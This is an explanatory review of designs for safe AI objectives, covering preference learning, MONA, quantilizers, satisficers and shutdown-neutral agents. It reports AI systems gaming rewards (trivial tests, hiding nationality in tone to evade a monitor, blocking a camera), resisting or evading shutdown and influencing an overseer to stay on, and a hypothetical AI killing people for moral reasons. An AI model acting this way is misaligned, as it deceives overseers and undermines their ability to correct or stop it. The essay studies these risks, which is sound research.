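### Would a deontological AI be safe?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI can be safe without being moral, and vice versa. An abusive chatbot is safe if only a few researchers can talk to it, while an AI that perfectly follows a respectable moral theory might still endanger humanity. If the two aims conflict and the risk is catastrophic, D'Alessandro would put safety first, partly because extinction is irreversible and nobody could be sure that the AI had the right morality.

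The danger comes from moderate forms of deontology, under which an action is justified only if its benefits far outweigh its harms. Anyone who has a child helps to cause both the pains and the pleasures in that child's life, so on these views having children is wrong unless the pleasures are expected to be far greater. An AI that reasoned this way might refuse to help people have children. But it might also expect people to use it, or a copy of it, to settle other galaxies and create at least 10²³ new lives. If its duty is to commit as few wrongs as possible over time, it could decide to disable or kill the ten billion people who would make it do this. Several philosophers defend the view that people should violate a few rights now if they would otherwise violate more later.

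This scenario requires the AI to regard creating lives as a harm, to take responsibility for its future acts and perhaps those of its copies, and to accept a smaller wrong now to avoid larger ones later. Designers could block the last step with a ban that applies to each act separately, so that the AI may not kill now even to prevent itself from doing worse later. Tarsney considers this refusal to commit one violation to prevent others a central feature of deontology.

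A risk budget could weaken that protection, because an agent trying to keep its lifetime total low has a reason to commit one violation to avoid five. Designers could prevent this by combining a ban on each act with a record of past risks, provided the agent uses the record only as a reason to refuse actions.

D'Alessandro also considers an AI that follows its moral theory unless this would break an absolute safety rule. Such a rule again needs a limit on how much risk it allows. With a simple threshold, the AI would have no basis for choosing between two forbidden options, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone. Barrington's rounding handles that choice because it compares expected deaths. D'Alessandro concludes only that there is no easy, uncontroversial way to make any moral theory safe by adding prohibitions. This is a much weaker claim than saying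 that deontological AI would be dangerous.

### Restating prohibitions as rankings of outcomes

Some philosophers argue that prohibitions and objectives differ less than they seem to, because we can *consequentialise* a moral theory by restating it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. MacAskill and Mogensen use a method of this kind, in which they describe each outcome so that it includes everything that matters morally, such as a broken promise or an intention to harm. They then rank the outcomes by the strength of the agent's moral reasons. The outcome in which the agent kills one person to save five ranks below the outcome in which the agent lets the five die.

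Outcomes described this way are really histories, and a utility function over histories can fit any behaviour, including obedience to a prohibition.

Restating a prohibition doesn't settle how it applies to risk. If a violation has a large finite disvalue, enough benefit can outweigh it. If the disvalue is infinite, any action that might lead to a violation has infinite expected disvalue, so the agent can't distinguish a tiny risk from a certainty. Tarsney points out that if fulfilling a duty also has infinite positive value, then any option with some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of violating one has an undefined expected value, and probably every option has both chances.

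The philosopher Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some theories can't be restated as consequentialism. Brown's definition requires one ranking of outcomes for all agents and at least one permissible option in every situation. It also includes a condition called dominance, which limits how verdicts can vary with the options available. A theory that allows true moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, doesn't fit the definition, because in any finite set of ranked options, at least one is as good as or better than every other.

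A prohibition that applies to each agent separately doesn't fit it either. Suppose a hospital forbids each of its robots to prop open a fire door, even to stop another robot from propping open two. If the first robot can stop the second only by propping open one door itself, it should let the second prop open two, so it must rank two doors propped open by the second above one propped open by itself. The second robot must rank them the other way round, because it should let the first prop open one door rather than prop open two itself. The hospital could give each robot its own ranking. If the robots all shared one that put two open doors below one, a robot would prop open a door whenever this stopped another from propping open two.

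## Learning a ranking of actions from human judgements

Rules and prohibitions require designers to decide in advance which actions are better. Designers could instead ask people to compare actions and let the agent learn from their answers.

A participant in a debate on the forum LessWrong put this idea simply. An agent R can act, and another agent H prefers some of R's actions to others, though H may not know all of these preferences. R's options include asking H, inferring H's preferences from H's behaviour, explaining consequences to H and switching itself off. A perfect R always takes the action that H most prefers, and the task is to build something as close to it as possible. If R is the hospital robot and H is the manager, the perfect robot takes the corridor, and this can be specified without defining happiness or value.

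Another participant replied that "preference" is as hard to define as "value". A manager may say that nobody should disturb patients, yet walk through the ward whenever the lift is slow. A robot would learn different rankings from asking the manager and from watching what the manager does, and choosing between them isn't a technical matter. If two managers disagree, the robot also needs a way to settle the dispute. Learning from behaviour also assumes that preferences follow a fairly simple pattern. If preferences in each situation were unrelated to those in any other, past behaviour would reveal nothing about new situations.

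These problems get worse as R becomes more capable. R may propose plans that H can't understand, so H may approve a plan and later regret it. H's own behaviour gives little evidence about such plans, since it covers only what a person can do. R might also change what H prefers.

The first participant answered that R needn't be perfect. This participant believed that self-driving software prevents more deaths than it causes, and that an agent using its best guess at H's preferences would likewise be better than one that ignored them. The critic objected that a small mistake in a formal definition can have very large effects. R only has to choose acceptable actions, which doesn't require H's full ranking, but the comparison with cars works only while mistakes stay small enough for people to notice and correct them.

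### Turning comparisons into a utility function

Developers of language models use a version of this scheme in which H is a large group of raters. A rater sees two histories, or two answers to the same prompt, and picks the better one, which is easier than giving each a score. The developers then usually fit the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option a reward r such that

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

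Researchers choose the rewards that make the recorded human choices most probable, then train the system to earn as much reward as possible. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) compares these rewards to the Elo ratings of chess players.

Suppose raters prefer the corridor to the ward in 90% of comparisons. The odds are 9 to 1, so the corridor's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If they prefer the ward to the fire door in 75% of comparisons, the ward's reward is higher by about 1.1. If the fire door's reward is set to 0, the ward's is 1.1 and the corridor's is 3.3. The model then predicts that raters would prefer the corridor to the fire door in 96% of comparisons, even if nobody has compared the two.

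A few comparisons can thus cover many options, but the result is again a utility function, and like any other it can omit things that matter. The gaps between scores also reflect how widely people agree, not how much is at stake. If 99% of raters slightly prefer a polite greeting to a curt one, the polite greeting scores 4.6 higher, which is four times the gap between the ward and the fire door.

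Munos and colleagues point out that maximising the reward can conflict with people's preferences even if the model fits those preferences perfectly. Suppose one driving style always produces histories with a reward of 0, while another produces a history with a reward of 10 on three trips in ten and −1 on the rest. The second has the higher average reward, 2.3, but raters would prefer it in only 49% of comparisons.

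### Three judges and a circle

The Bradley–Terry model can't fit every set of preferences. Suppose three judges rank the robot's routes as follows.

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Corridor | Ward | Fire door |
| Doctor | Ward | Fire door | Corridor |
| Porter | Fire door | Corridor | Ward |

Two of the three judges prefer the corridor to the ward, two prefer the ward to the fire door, and two prefer the fire door to the corridor. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences are circular. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this a Condorcet cycle.

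No utility function fits the majority's preferences, because the corridor would need a higher utility than the ward, the ward than the fire door, and the fire door than the corridor. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithms of the odds must add up to zero around any cycle, since the sum adds and subtracts each reward once. Here the judges split two to one on each pair, so each logarithm is about 0.7 and the sum is about 2.1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a nonzero sum rules out an exact fit. The model's closest fit gives all three routes the same reward, which predicts an even split on each pair.

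Whichever route the robot always takes, a majority prefers some other route. But suppose it picks each route with probability one third, and compare its pick with the corridor. If it picks the corridor, the two are equal, which counts as a half. If it picks the ward, one judge in three prefers its choice, and if it picks the fire door, two in three do. On average its pick wins

(1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2

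The same holds against the ward and the fire door, and so against any mixture of the three. No plan beats the lottery.

A lottery also responds more smoothly than reward maximisation to small changes in opinion. Suppose 34 people share the pharmacist's ranking, 33 the doctor's and 33 the porter's. When everyone ranks every option, the Bradley–Terry model puts the options in the same order as the *Borda rule*, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it in each person's ranking. The corridor gets 101 points, the ward 100 and the fire door 99, so a robot that maximises reward always takes the corridor. If one person switches from the pharmacist's ranking to the doctor's, the ward comes first and the robot always goes through the ward. In the lottery that nothing beats, the same switch only raises the ward's probability from 32% to 34% and lowers the fire door's from 34%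 to 32%, while the corridor's stays at 34%.

This treats disagreement fairly, but it doesn't make the robot safe, because the robot props open the fire door on about a third of its trips. If that is dangerous, the hospital has to rule it out before anyone votes. Whichever route the robot draws, two of the original three judges would have preferred the same other route.

### Training without a reward model

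*Nash learning from human feedback*, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, looks for such a lottery. They train a model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is the policy that does best against its strongest rival. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if two players both use it, neither can gain by switching. If one answer beats every other by majority, the policy always gives that answer.

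*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find a policy that no other policy beats by training a single agent. The agent produces several histories, a judge compares each pair, and each history earns a reward equal to the share of the others it beats. The paper proves that the average of the policies from all rounds of training approaches the unbeaten policy. In simulated control tasks, the method learned from fewer samples than methods with a reward model. It also handled a preference that depended on the whole history, in which the agent had to earn as much as possible in the first three-quarters of a run without crossing a limit in the last quarter. When groups of judges were combined so that their preferences formed a cycle, a reward model always led to a policy with no randomness.

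The average may settle even if the agent itself doesn't. When a robot mostly takes the corridor, the fire door wins two comparisons out of three. Once it mostly uses the fire door, the ward wins, and after that the corridor. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that some training methods can keep cycling like this, and recommends tying the system more closely to a fixed earlier model. Munos and colleagues use a similar penalty, which makes the final policy settle but shifts the equilibrium. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that another algorithm reaches the original equilibrium without a penalty, as long as an equilibrium exists that gives every option a nonzero probability.

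Other successors address practical problems. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that an earlier self-play method gets worse when the judge confidently prefers one of two answers that mean almost the same thing, so it adjusts for how similar the answers are. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats training as a game in which one player moves first. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models.

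Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization and ran it on two small language models. After three rounds of training, a judge preferred the Llama model's answers to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o 45.3% of the time, up from 31.7%, and the Mistral model's 18.4% of the time, up from 6.8%. GPT-4o was the judge, and it also supplied example answers and rated the training data, which may have inflated the gains. Tsai and colleagues note that the practical version of the method lacks the theory's guarantees. It also rates each answer separately, and preferences based on such ratings can't be circular, so the gains aren't evidence that handling circular preferences helps.

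*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) compares Nash learning with Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that relies on the Bradley–Terry model without training a separate reward model. It gives computer-checked proofs that if the penalty in Nash learning is too weak, an answer can become less likely because someone ranks it higher. The result of Nash learning can also depend on the order in which developers train on two batches of feedback. Direct Preference Optimization has neither problem.

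### Approval before the results are known

Comparing whole histories has another weakness, which is that raters see how things turned out. An agent can then gain by arranging results that look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind that includes Rohin Shah, propose in *MONA* (2025) that an overseer should judge each action before seeing its results. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

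immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose a hospital robot could unplug a door sensor and then prop open the fire door without anyone knowing. Ordinary training reinforces the unplugging because the delivery that follows is fast and seems harmless. Under MONA, the robot gets no reward for the unplugging unless the overseer sees a use for it, even if the overseer never suspects a trick. Because the overseer judges actions as they come up, designers also don't have to put everything an agent might need to know into its objective beforehand.

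Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings.

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, nationality didn't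 affect the decisions.
- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it saw this happen. Agents with a long planning horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. The MONA agent didn't.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports results for a version of the camera test with neural networks. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs. The MONA agent never cheated, and it did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of runs. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so this agent may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task.

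The approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, this time to influence the copy. They describe a range of options, from an overseer who asks "would this help me finish the task?" to one who waits for the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Options closer to waiting for the final result allow better performance but give less protection.

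MONA also lowers performance, because an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems, but thought more capable systems might need it. MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action, and an agent searching for the action with the highest approval will tend to find ones the overseer overrates.

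### Judging by an ethical constitution

People can't judge every action of a widely used system, so developers often write down principles (a "constitution") and have another model apply them. The choice of principles might matter a great deal if objectives about actions are safer than objectives about outcomes. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) compared four constitutions. Three were based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics respectively, and the fourth required the model to serve humans and leave ultimate goals to them.

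The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small model trained only to be helpful. For each constitution, a larger model criticised and revised the small model's replies to harmful requests. The researchers then trained the small model on 500 of these revised replies and 500 ordinary helpful ones. They tested it on 240 harmful requests, and on 360 statements to see which ethical view it agreed with.

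| Constitution | Harmful replies | Harmful replies if safety training covered only harassment | Agreement with deontology | Agreement with utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | – | 63% | 61% |
| Virtue ethics | 4.4% | 22.0% | 69% | 59% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 63% | 16% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13% | 82% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 30% | 25% |

Every constitution made the model much safer, even when the safety training covered only harassment, so judgements about one kind of request carried over to others. The models also picked up much of their constitutions' ethical outlook from examples of refusing harmful requests. The deontological model's answers, however, agreed with deontology no more than before, though they had shifted against utilitarianism.

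The results don't show that rules about actions make a model safer than concern for outcomes does. The deontological and consequentialist models were about equally safe after broad training, and the consequentialist one was safer after training on harassment alone. But the test was unlikely to distinguish them, because a model following any of the four constitutions should refuse harmful requests, though for different reasons. The difference should matter most when breaking a rule would bring a large benefit, and when the model is carrying out a plan instead of answering a question.

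### Ranking an agent's next actions

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ranked actions for an agent that carries out tasks. Their October 2026 method, SURE-Act, adds a small model that selects the kind of action a tool-using agent should take next: ask the user, search for information, make a change it can undo or make one it can't.

To get training data, they saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points. From each one, they tried every permitted kind of action for one turn and then let the original agent finish the task. This gave 3,115 results, which they scored as

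success − λ · cost − η · critical error

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required permission. They trained the small model to predict these results and to put the actions at each decision point in the right order. Training on the order as well as the results raised the score of the chosen actions by 0.0309.

On 89 unfamiliar task families, SURE-Act raised the benchmark's overall score by 0.0575, 0.0216 and 0.0252 for agents of three sizes, though the first two gains might be due to the choice of tasks. SURE-Act worked only because it handed control back to the agent after making the same choice three times in a row. In another test, steering the agent throughout lowered the score by 0.0707. Critical errors became more common even where scores rose, and Liu and colleagues say the result concerns competence, not safety.

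Human judgement enters this ranking only through the formula. SURE-Act ranks actions by their results, so anything the formula leaves out or weighs wrongly also distorts the ranking. Each label also comes from a single run, and repeating the labelling three times changed the best action at 345 of 725 decision points. The researchers proved that learning from single runs can put actions in the wrong order. Suppose propping open a fire door saves a few minutes on nine trips out of ten and leads to a disaster on the tenth. Propping it open wins nine comparisons out of ten, so a method that gives too much weight to frequent wins may rank it first.

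### Asking for the best action

A more radical proposal is to do without a trained reward. Developers would train a model to predict text and then to answer questions correctly. At each step, they would describe the situation and their goals in words, ask the model for the best action, and carry out its answer. The model would predict what people will consider best in hindsight. Supporters argue that because the model never learns to maximise a measurement, nothing in its training would encourage it to tamper with one. A reward-trained agent that had to raise readings on a happiness scanner might hack the scanner, whereas this model would only predict that people would object to the hack.

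The proposal depends on the model having no goals of its own. Its supporters suggest a test for this, but a model without goals can fail it. A researcher tells the model, "If you answer yes, I will put the queen of hearts on the table. If you answer no, I will put down a random card. Will the card be a heart?" A model that tries to make its predictions come true should answer yes. The supporters expect a model that only predicts to answer no, since most cards aren't hearts. However, the card depends on the answer, so such a model has to take its own likely answer into account. If it assigns probability *p* to answering yes, the chance of a heart is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4, which is more than half whenever *p* is above one third. A model that has no goals and assigns equal probability to yes and no would therefore also answer yes.

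The same circularity could be dangerous. Suppose one action is good for the user, while another is bad but would persuade the user that it was best. Whichever action the model predicted the user would judge best, taking it would make the prediction correct. Supporters propose training the model on examples in which it chooses honestly, and having a person and several earlier versions of the model approve new examples. This helps only if the examples generalise and the earlier versions don't share the same faults.

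Judging actions in hindsight is also risky. To perform well, the model would have to learn from its own experience, and the proposal is to train it on the actions that looked best afterwards. Repeating this many times favours actions that produce good-looking results, much as rewarding those results would. MONA avoids this by having the overseer judge actions before the results are known. "Best in hindsight" also does not specify whose judgement counts or when they should make it, which were among the original objections to R and H.

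## Choosing from a ranking without always taking the top option

An agent that always takes the top option in a ranking is still a maximiser, whether the ranking came from rules or from human judgements. If it searches ten thousand plans and the ranking wrongly puts a disastrous one first, the agent will carry it out. Under other choice rules, the agent usually chooses a worse plan but has some protection against such errors.

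### Drawing at random from trusted plans

In the mid-2010s, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that starts from a trusted set of plans, such as those people would make for the same task. It ranks the plans, keeps the best fraction q, such as the top tenth, and picks one of these at random. It needs only a ranking, because the size of the gaps between plans doesn't affect which ones are in the top tenth.

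Suppose a hospital collects 10,000 routes that its porters might take, exactly one of which would lead to a disaster, and its robot ranks them by speed. If the disastrous route is the fastest, a maximiser always takes it. A quantilizer with q at 10% picks at random from the fastest 1,000, so its chance of disaster is 0.1%. That is ten times the 0.01% risk of picking at random from all 10,000, and it is the highest risk possible with this q.

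The general guarantee follows from how the draw works. Let P(x) be the probability of plan x in the trusted set. In the formula given by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a plan above the cut-off gets probability P(x)/q, a plan below it gets zero, and plans tied at the cut-off share what is left. No plan's probability Q(x) is therefore more than P(x)/q. If h(x) is the harm a plan does, and harm is never negative, then

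E_Q[h] = Σ Q(x) · h(x) ≤ Σ (P(x)/q) · h(x) = (1/q) · E_P[h]

Expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted set, and designers don't need to know which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe enough even if nobody can tell whether a particular apple is good.

A smaller q gives faster routes but a weaker guarantee. At q = 0.01%, the robot takes the single fastest route and the guarantee is worthless. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward readings may be wrong, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own cut-off as it learns.

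The guarantee also gives little or no protection if the trusted plans are themselves risky. With q at 10%, it allows a 50% risk of disaster if 5% of the trusted plans lead to disaster, and certain disaster if 10% do. Even when each draw is fairly safe, the risk builds up with repetition. Over 1,000 independent deliveries, a 0.1% risk each time gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 10% for routes drawn from the whole trusted set.

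The risk grows if the agent draws each step of a plan separately, because every step can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 1/q. With three steps and a q of 10%, a sequence that people would follow once in 10,000 attempts could have a probability of one in ten. Drawing whole plans avoids this compounding, but a long task has far too many possible plans to rank.

The derivation also assumes that the harm from each use of a plan doesn't depend on how often the plan is used. A shortcut through a ward may bother nobody if one porter in a hundred takes it, but cause real trouble if a fleet of robots takes it on every tenth trip. Obtaining a trusted set is also difficult, as *Embedded Agency* points out. For example, a model trained to imitate porters might suggest disastrous routes more often than porters do.

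Even where it works, the method makes an agent somewhat less capable, because the agent rarely chooses plans that people would almost never think of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, predicts that weaker optimisation will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and not just the dangerous parts.

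### Aiming for a target

A *satisficer* accepts any option that is good enough. If a hospital asks a robot to make a delivery within ten minutes, the routes through the corridor, the ward and the fire door all qualify. The robot can still choose the fire door, or maximise speed, because the fastest route is also good enough.

Heitzig and colleagues, whose project looks for AI designs that don't maximise, close this gap by asking the agent to hit a target and not exceed it. In their simplest design, the goal or *aspiration* is that the expected total of some quantity should equal a given number. The agent has a model of the world and proceeds as follows:

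1. It works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation and with each action.
2. It gives each action a target of its own, as close to the current target as that action allows.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average come out right.
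4. After acting, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range now open to it, and repeats the process.

In one example, an agent can walk to a market or take a bus that gets there in time on two days out of three. At the market it can buy three apples or six, and its target is to bring home three on average. If the agent walks, it buys three. If it takes the bus, its expected total is between two and four, depending on how many it buys, so the target of three is halfway along that range. When the bus arrives in time, the new target is therefore 4.5, halfway between three and six, and the agent tosses a coin to decide which number to buy. It averages 4.5 apples when the bus is on time and gets none when it is late, which gives an overall average of three.

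Heitzig and colleagues proved that the algorithm always meets its target on average, as long as the model of the world is correct and the target is achievable. But a correct average isn't enough for safety. An agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. There are usually many policies that meet a target and only a few that reach a maximum, so designers have room to favour safer ones. Accepting a range of totals instead of an exact one gives them more policies to choose from.

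The safety criteria are meant to apply to any task, without describing human values. One measures how much disorder the agent could cause if it tried, and another measures how far the final state of the world is from the initial one. Simple criteria can fail. In one test, an agent had a week to gather 14 apples, at most six a day. A criterion that kept the agent's targets away from the extremes of what was possible made it gather six apples on each of the first two days. A criterion that penalised extreme daily harvests made it do nothing for four days and then rush. Both criteria were based only on the next step, and the researchers have since turned to criteria that account for later steps.

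They also warn against minimising the sum of all the criteria, since this would be another incomplete objective. They prefer to filter out the worst actions, or to make safer actions more likely without always taking the safest. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to targets for several quantities at once.

The results so far are mostly proofs and small examples. The design requires a fixed decision algorithm, separate from the model of the world, whereas today's leading systems learn both together in one network. An agent could also meet a modest target by handing the job to another system that maximises, a problem the researchers have not addressed.

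### Staying close to uninformed behaviour

Marklund and colleagues, who proved that a safe objective for a very capable agent may need an impractical amount of detail, also proved a more hopeful result. They call it Goldilocks' Law. Take the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or about what people want, and let P₀ be the rule of picking one of them at random. The agent then chooses the probabilities P that maximise

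λ · (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The number λ sets how hard the agent optimises. At zero it just follows P₀, and as λ grows it pays more attention to the proxy.

Their Theorem 3 shows that for any limit, however small, on the bits of information a proxy may contain about people's wishes, some proxy within that limit and some λ let the agent do better than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in how well they really turn out.

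A proxy can help even when it carries very little information. Suppose two policies look equally good, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. Picking at random gives 0.5 on average. A proxy that identifies the better policy 51% of the time carries only about 0.0003 bits of information, yet following it gives 0.502 on average. With two policies, the agent can safely always choose the one with the higher proxy score, but with an enormous number, the highest-scoring policy is probably worth much less than its score suggests, so λ has to be small.

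The penalty works much like a quantilizer. The best P multiplies each policy's original probability by a factor that grows with the policy's proxy score. If these scores lie between −1 and 1, no probability can rise by more than a factor of e^(2λ). When λ is 1.15, this limit is about 10, the same as for a quantilizer with q at 10%.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the right proxy or λ, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny, as in the example. Uninformed behaviour is also a very low baseline, since an untrained robot mostly falls over. Language model developers use a more useful baseline when they penalise departures from a pretrained model. Marklund and colleagues count this, along with stopping training early, as a practical way to limit optimisation, but note that it also limits how much good the system can do.

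### No preference about when shutdown happens

A partial ordering leaves some options unranked, so the agent needs a rule for choosing among them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes using these gaps to remove an agent's motive for resisting shutdown. The agent would have preferences between trajectories of the same length, measured in steps before shutdown, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Here, having no preference means choosing at random.

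A POST agent has no preference between a shorter and a longer history, however much either is improved. Exact indifference would not be enough, because one extra delivery in the longer history would give the agent a reason to stay on.

Thornley argues that such an agent wouldn't toss a coin and resist shutdown half the time, because an agent in the real world never chooses between certain shutdown times. Whatever it does, an early shutdown and a late one both remain possible, and its actions only change their probabilities. Thornley adds a condition that any competent agent should meet. The agent won't give anything up to shift probability between results when it has no preference among them, just as a customer who is happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream won't bribe the seller to favour pistachio.

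POST and this condition, with a few technical assumptions, imply *neutrality*. Neutrality means that if one option is at least as good as another for every possible shutdown time, and better for at least one, the agent chooses the first, regardless of how the options affect the probability of each shutdown time. Thornley's example is an agent that only wants to make paperclips.

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Expected total |
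|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

A maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time and allows shutdown, because resisting would leave it one paperclip worse off each time (0 instead of 1, or 2 instead of 3). Resisting nearly always uses some time or energy, so Thornley expects neutral agents almost never to resist, even if their goals are as bad as this one's.

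Neutrality alone leaves many choices open. Suppose an agent can earn either $1 now or, if it is still running, $3 later. Waiting earns more unless the agent is shut down first. Thornley therefore extends the rule to make the agent add up its expected utility for each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. Earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

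In practice, the agent ranks its options and takes the top one. It behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. The unranked pairs matter mainly during training, when the agent learns from them to ignore the probabilities of being shut down at different times.

### Training agents to be neutral

The training method gives an agent the same task many times without letting it remember its earlier attempts. The reward shrinks when the agent repeats a history length it has chosen often. Because the agent can't remember which lengths it has used, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as it can at that length. Thornley and others first tried this on very simple agents that learned one small grid at a time.

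Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, moved on to neural networks and unfamiliar tasks. Some of their agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. On new grids, these agents scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 means that early and late shutdown are equally likely. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available in the time they had chosen than agents with ordinary training did. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

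The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. They then tested the models on new prompts of the same kind and on a harder set. In the harder set, the models could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for each possible shutdown time, which still raised the expected score.

| Measure | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
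|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a longer history | 99.5%, 48.7% | 78.9%, 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62%, 30% | 42%, 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59%, 0.6% | 53%, 0% |

The models were trained only on choices whose results were certain, so the change on the harder set is evidence that the training generalises as Thornley's argument predicts. But according to that argument, a neutral agent *never* gives anything up to delay shutdown, and the trained models still gave that choice a probability of 23% to 30%. Llama also departed slightly from neutrality, becoming less likely to affect shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every shutdown time. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer in order to stay on, and training cut how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

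All of these models answered questions about shutdown rather than working as agents with a real off switch. Cullen and colleagues plan tests in more realistic environments. They also want to find out whether neutrality is easier to instil reliably than good goals, and the proposal's value as a safeguard depends on that.

### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. A tax-dodger might reason that they will be richer if they don't pay, whether or not they go to jail, and ignore that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best within each possible lifespan but ignores the chance to live longer. If pressing a button gives the agent time to reach a second coin, it still presses only half the time, however valuable that coin is.

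The agent makes no mistake by its own preferences, since it doesn't prefer the longer history, but its users bear the loss. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves this loss out, because it compares an agent only with the best that agent could have done in the time it chose. The loss is easier to accept where people can decide to keep a useful agent running.

Thorstad also doubts that the loss is necessary. An agent that cares about what people want would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and would comply. In one study that Thorstad discusses, three leading models often got round a shutdown script to finish a list of maths problems, but a later study found that they stopped once told exactly how to comply. Thornley intends neutrality for cases where training has failed to make an agent care about what people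 want, so the two disagree mostly about how likely that failure is.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is not shut down early. Early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works honestly. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. The neutral agent steals, because stealing leaves it a dollar richer whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can then switch the agent off and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a good answer for theft, but it doesn't help if the agent's first mistake is irreversible.

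Resisting shutdown may sometimes leave the agent no worse off by its own standards. For example, it might build a factory on top of its off switch because that is the most convenient site, so Thornley recommends having several switches. In a subtler case, surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful and so can expect to make many more paperclips, which makes resisting look better for late shutdown times. Thornley points out that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

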